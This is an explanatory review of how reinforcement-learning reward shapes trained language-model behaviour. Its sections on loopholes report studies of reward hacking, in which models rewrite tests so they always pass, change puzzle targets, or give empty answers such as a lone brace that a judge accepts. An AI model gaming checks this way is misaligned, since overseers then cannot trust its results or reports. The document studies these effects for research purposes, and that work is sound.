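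The theorem also does not give the time needed to cross the valley. In the standard theory of such processes, the wait to leave the lower peak grows roughly as $e^{2\eta\Delta r/\sigma^2}$, where $\Delta r$ is the height of that peak above the pass between the two peaks. If the noise is weak enough to make solutions a million times denser at the lower peak than at the pass, the waiting time contains the same factor of a million.

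### Has population search crossed a valley in practice?

The HELIX experiments provide a better example than the theorem. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The researchers first tried OpenEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and selection keeps the better ones. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it made 4,147 attempts, of which only 12 used a standard numerical optimiser instead of adjusting the circles' coordinates directly. All 12 scored zero because of small errors or time limits, so selection discarded them. OpenEvolve's best score was 1.956, but programs of the discarded kind can score above 2.0 once corrected.

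This is a valley in the space of programs, at least for small edits, because replacing a working method with an unfinished better one lowers the score to zero before it can rise. OpenEvolve had a population but still failed, because its selection rule removed the intermediates that tunnelling requires. HELIX rewards differences between solutions and reached 2.636 with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model.

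HELIX did better on this task and on predicting house prices than either GRPO alone or the evolutionary part without training. But the GRPO-only version also had no earlier solutions in its prompt, so it started every attempt from scratch. The comparison supports combining training, stored solutions and diversity, but it doesn't show that a population crossed a valley that GRPO could not have crossed from the same starting points.

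Population search has crossed valleys in digital organisms and toy landscapes. These studies do not show that it can cross valleys that policy gradients cannot when both methods have similar noise and access to earlier solutions. For evolution strategies on language models, the evidence is consistent with different smoothing of the reward landscape and better progress on plateaus. A convincing test would use a task with a known valley, such as the 20-step chain with penalties, and give each method the same number of episodes. It would also track whether successful solutions descended from lower-reward solutions in the valley or crossed it in a single jump.

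## Arguments from reward to the behaviour that training produces

People often predict how a trained AI system will behave from the reward alone. They argue that if behaviour A earns more reward than behaviour B, training will produce A. People also use this selection argument to predict motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward itself, while others expect them to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Both groups can argue that reinforcement learning favours the behaviour that their predicted motive would produce.

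### What the argument assumes

The argument holds for an idealised learner that multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta r}$ in each round. Suppose A earns 0.1 more than B but starts out a billion times rarer. With $\eta=1$, A overtakes B after about 207 rounds. A real run that samples 256 answers per update for 300 updates draws 76,800 answers, and the chance that any of them is A is about 1 in 13,000. The argument therefore applies to a real run only if the policy samples A.

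The learner must also detect that A is better. Distinguishing a success rate of 51% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 samples of each behaviour. A policy gradient can accumulate this evidence over many updates, but the policy may converge on B first.

Finally, there must be no barrier between A and the current policy. Policy gradients learned the worse behaviour in the 20-step chain with penalties and, from some starting policies, on the small grid with two rewards.

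### Reward as reinforcement

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* summarises the opposing view that reward is not the optimisation target and instead "chisels" context-dependent patterns of thought into the system. The policy gradient formula supports this, because the reward only determines how strongly an update moves the policy towards or away from the actions it took. Training thus strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and it can't directly strengthen one that never ran.

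Reward also can't distinguish between computations that lead to the same actions. A model that earns reward when its program passes a set of tests may learn to write working programs or to make tests pass. As long as the tests catch every error, both earn the same reward, so the return landscape is flat between them. Evolution is a precedent, since natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet produced people who use contraception.

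This view rules out less for language models than for networks that start from random parameters. Pretraining data includes text about rewards, tests and cheating, so a pretrained model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

A common reply is that higher reward, or lower loss in supervised training, is still strong evidence about where training will end up. Gradient descent regularly builds abilities that no part of the initial network had, through many small changes that each help a little. The evidence supports this reply when the policy already samples both behaviours and the difference in reward is large. For instance, the arithmetic models of Krishnamurthy and colleagues learned to pick the right method for each kind of problem if they had seen both methods, but never learned a method they lacked. The reply is less reliable when the difference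 is small, since the less accurate format became dominant in one *Echo Chamber* experiment.

Another reply is that training tends to reach broad basins rather than isolated optima. If a slightly worse version of a policy receives almost no reward, noisy updates are unlikely to reach that policy or stay there. The simulated drone that lost its optimal policy and the robust humanoids that evolution strategies produced both fit this account. But ordinary training also produced robot policies that were far less stable than others with the same average return, so this is only a tendency, and its strength depends on how much noise the training method adds.

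Defenders of the selection argument accept some of these limits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out many of the concrete ways motives can arise.

### Which loopholes a model finds

*Reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, is a good test case because researchers can measure what each behaviour earns. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models the number puzzle Countdown as two program files. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other holds the test. A model can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewarded correct formatting and passing the test, while a hidden check recorded whether the solution was right.

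Rewriting the test works every time, unlike trying to solve the puzzle, so the selection argument implies that every model will learn to cheat. Under GRPO, only two of eight models did, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then took the models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on 15,599 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept only answers that passed the test, a standard filter, but some passed because o4-mini had cheated when it found no solution. These cheats made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But during training, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

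A follow-up experiment varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In three smaller models, cheating started later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B had cheated less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning, but reached about 80% with any of the three shares. The 5% set had 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

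Earlier training may also affect how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The two models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only cause of the difference.

Khalifa and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data but did not predict which hack would win. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made such predictions before training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge of its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". If the policy produces such an answer with probability $p$ and the judge accepts it with probability $a$, then an update with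 256 answers contains on average

$$E=256\,p\,a$$

rewarded copies of it. The researchers call this number *exposure*.

Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 loopholes under study, so even a judge that accepted all such answers would reward at most about eight of them in 300 updates. The loopholes that the model learned first in the main experiment had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then. Runs that started from a model without planted loopholes showed no hacking.

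Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the loopholes in the fine-tuning data at different rates, independently of how often the judges accepted them. They counted a loophole as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 of 36 main runs. In six further runs they planted only two loopholes, chosen so that the judge accepted the more frequent one less often. The table shows how often each measure identified the loophole that took hold first.

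| Basis of the prediction | Main runs with hacking (12) | Runs with two loopholes (6) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 | 2 |
| How often the model produces it | 2 | 4 |
| Exposure, the product of both | 12 | 6 |

The top row shows the simplest form of the selection argument, which did poorly because the model sampled some of the best loopholes too rarely. In two of the runs, a loophole accepted 61% of the time took hold before one accepted 90% of the time.

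In three of the four runs where the loophole with the lower acceptance rate spread first, the better loophole began to spread 10, 20 or 130 updates later and had replaced it by the end. Early in training, almost any accepted answer earns more than the average reward. Once one loophole dominates, the average approaches that loophole's acceptance rate, and only a loophole with a higher rate can still become more common. Yao and colleagues predicted the same two stages for correct answers with different rewards. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the better loophole by the second stage, so the worse one remained. The order of rewards predicted the final outcome only when the model still produced the better loophole after the first stage.

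Hacking also depended on question difficulty. In the main runs, it appeared only on problems that the base model had solved about 17% of the time, not on those it had solved about 76% of the time. A loophole accepted 61% of the time earns less than honest work on the easier problems, so the selection argument is correct here. The experiments are limited because the researchers planted the loopholes, used one small policy and started all the seeded main runs from only three fine-tuned versions of it.

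When hacking takes over also varies. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. In its programming experiments, the same starting model followed very different courses under different training settings, and onset varied between runs with the same settings.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues instead that hacking is a structural consequence of optimising imperfect rewards with capable models, not of particular training choices. The two positions are compatible if more capable models sample more hacks. Training history would then have less effect on whether a model hacks than on which hack it learns and when.

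A similar sequence can occur without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the answer. Three of the five models used it, often only after several games, and a model that had hacked once was much more likely to do so again. Memory of the first success may explain this, but some ten-game runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start.

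These results do not show that a model pursues reward for its own sake. A model that answers with a single brace has learned to output a string that the judge accepts, and training would reinforce that behaviour regardless of what the model represents about reward.

### Preferences that later training fails to remove

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues reported a case in which the more rewarding behaviour is known exactly. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently, and built training sets in which the first group supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers. They trained three base models with up to three methods: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

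In the GRPO stage, the model answered each question eight times and was rewarded for answers that matched a single target, which was the first group's answer with probability $p$ and the second group's otherwise. If $p$ is 60%, a model that always gives the first group's answer earns the reward 60% of the time, while one that copies the 60:40 mixture earns it 52% of the time. The selection argument therefore implies that the trained model will always give the larger group's answer.

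Training did amplify the imbalance on questions that the training data covered, but GRPO fell well short of this prediction. Complete agreement would put the models an average of 25 percentage points beyond the training mixture, across the uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%. GRPO went 1 to 15 points beyond the mixture after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 0.2 to 8 points after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO doesn't need the model to sample both answers, and after supervised fine-tuning it went 14 to 18 points beyond the mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has too little signal to learn from when most of the eight answers agree.

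Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the most probable answer. A model that gave the first group's answer 60% probability on every question would count as agreeing with that group completely. When the researchers scored the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank but did not disappear. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before they answered.

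The researchers also tested whether later training could undo a preference. They began with eleven versions of each model, fine-tuned on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, and looked for a final mixture that would bring each version back to equal agreement. The table shows how many versions never returned to equal agreement.

| Training after the first supervised stage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
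|---|---|---|---|
| More supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO alone or GRPO alone | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained only on Republican answers kept its Republican preference even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. The likely obstacle is a plateau, since the model almost never sampled a Democratic answer. There was no valley to cross, because any Democratic answer would have immediately received a higher reward. The two-stage sequences in the table are harder to interpret because their middle stage repeated the original mixture and so trained the preference a second time.

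Liu and colleagues repeated the political experiments with three random seeds to check the role of chance. For a given mixture, the agreement score typically varied by 1 to 8 percentage points between seeds, but the overall pattern of amplification stayed the same, so the starting preference mattered far more than the seed. The smallest effects are less certain. On political questions, GRPO after supervised fine-tuning amplified the imbalance in Qwen3-8B by only 1.9 points on average, while the amplification at a given mixture varied by about 7 points between seeds.

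The models may have learned something narrower than the word "values" suggests. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options also reversed the effect of the training mixture on the models' agreement. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers.

### Effects of earlier rewards on later learning

Earlier rewards can also change how quickly a model learns something new. In November 2026, Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model chooses A or B twice (*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, 2026). One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The design comes from research on learned helplessness, in which only one of two animals could end an electric shock.

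Both copies then learned a new version of the game, with only their parameters carried over. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, with an average advantage of 4 percentage points of expected reward. The advantage also appeared with eight newly trained starting models and with a model three times as large. After 16 updates, however, both copies performed about equally well.

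By the end of the first stage, however, the two copies had practised different answers. A second experiment therefore gave both copies the same answers in the same order and the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's came in episodes chosen regardless of the answers. The first copy again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs, with an average lead of 8.7 points over the first eight updates.

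In the first experiment, current performance was a poor guide to later learning, since the faster copy started behind on two of the four new target sequences. To find the source of its advantage, Schulz used a linear approximation that predicts how each training step changes a copy's answers. Swapping the copies' responses to training reversed the predicted advantage, whereas their starting answers alone produced almost none.

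The experiments used small models and toy games, and the model already knew the rewarded sequence. They also don't show that earlier control changes where training ends. But speed can decide the outcome when two behaviours compete, because the one that improves first gets sampled more. The selection argument omits this effect if it is based only on the final rewards.

### Barriers to reaching and leaving a behaviour

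A barrier can keep training away from a harmful behaviour. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5, successful cheating earns 1 and failed cheating earns −1. If cheating succeeds with probability $c$, it earns $2c-1$ on average, which is more than honest work earns only if $c$ exceeds 75%. A model that succeeds less often than this will therefore cheat less and less, and get little practice at it. The same effect stopped a policy from learning which action should follow a rare first choice, but here it helps the designer by keeping the model from learning to cheat well.

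This protection is easy to lose, because the model may become good at cheating on other tasks with weaker checks, or may learn to cheat from a few examples, as some models did in *Countdown-Code*. A designer who relies on a barrier therefore needs to know what the model has already learned, including from other models' answers.

The same kind of barrier can keep a model in a harmful behaviour after the designer has corrected the reward. Suppose the designer closes a loophole after the model has learned to cheat in all but one of every 10,000 answers. Cheating now earns nothing, but the model is on a plateau because only about 0.08% of groups of eight answers contain an honest attempt, and that attempt may fail. The cheating models in *Countdown-Code* probably cheated less consistently than this, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave other answers in about 15% of samples.

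The Llama model that kept its Republican answers was much closer to this situation. More supervised fine-tuning could restore balance from the same starting point, because it shows the model the other answer whether or not the model would have sampled it. To remove an entrenched behaviour, a designer may therefore have to correct the reward and also supply examples of the alternative.
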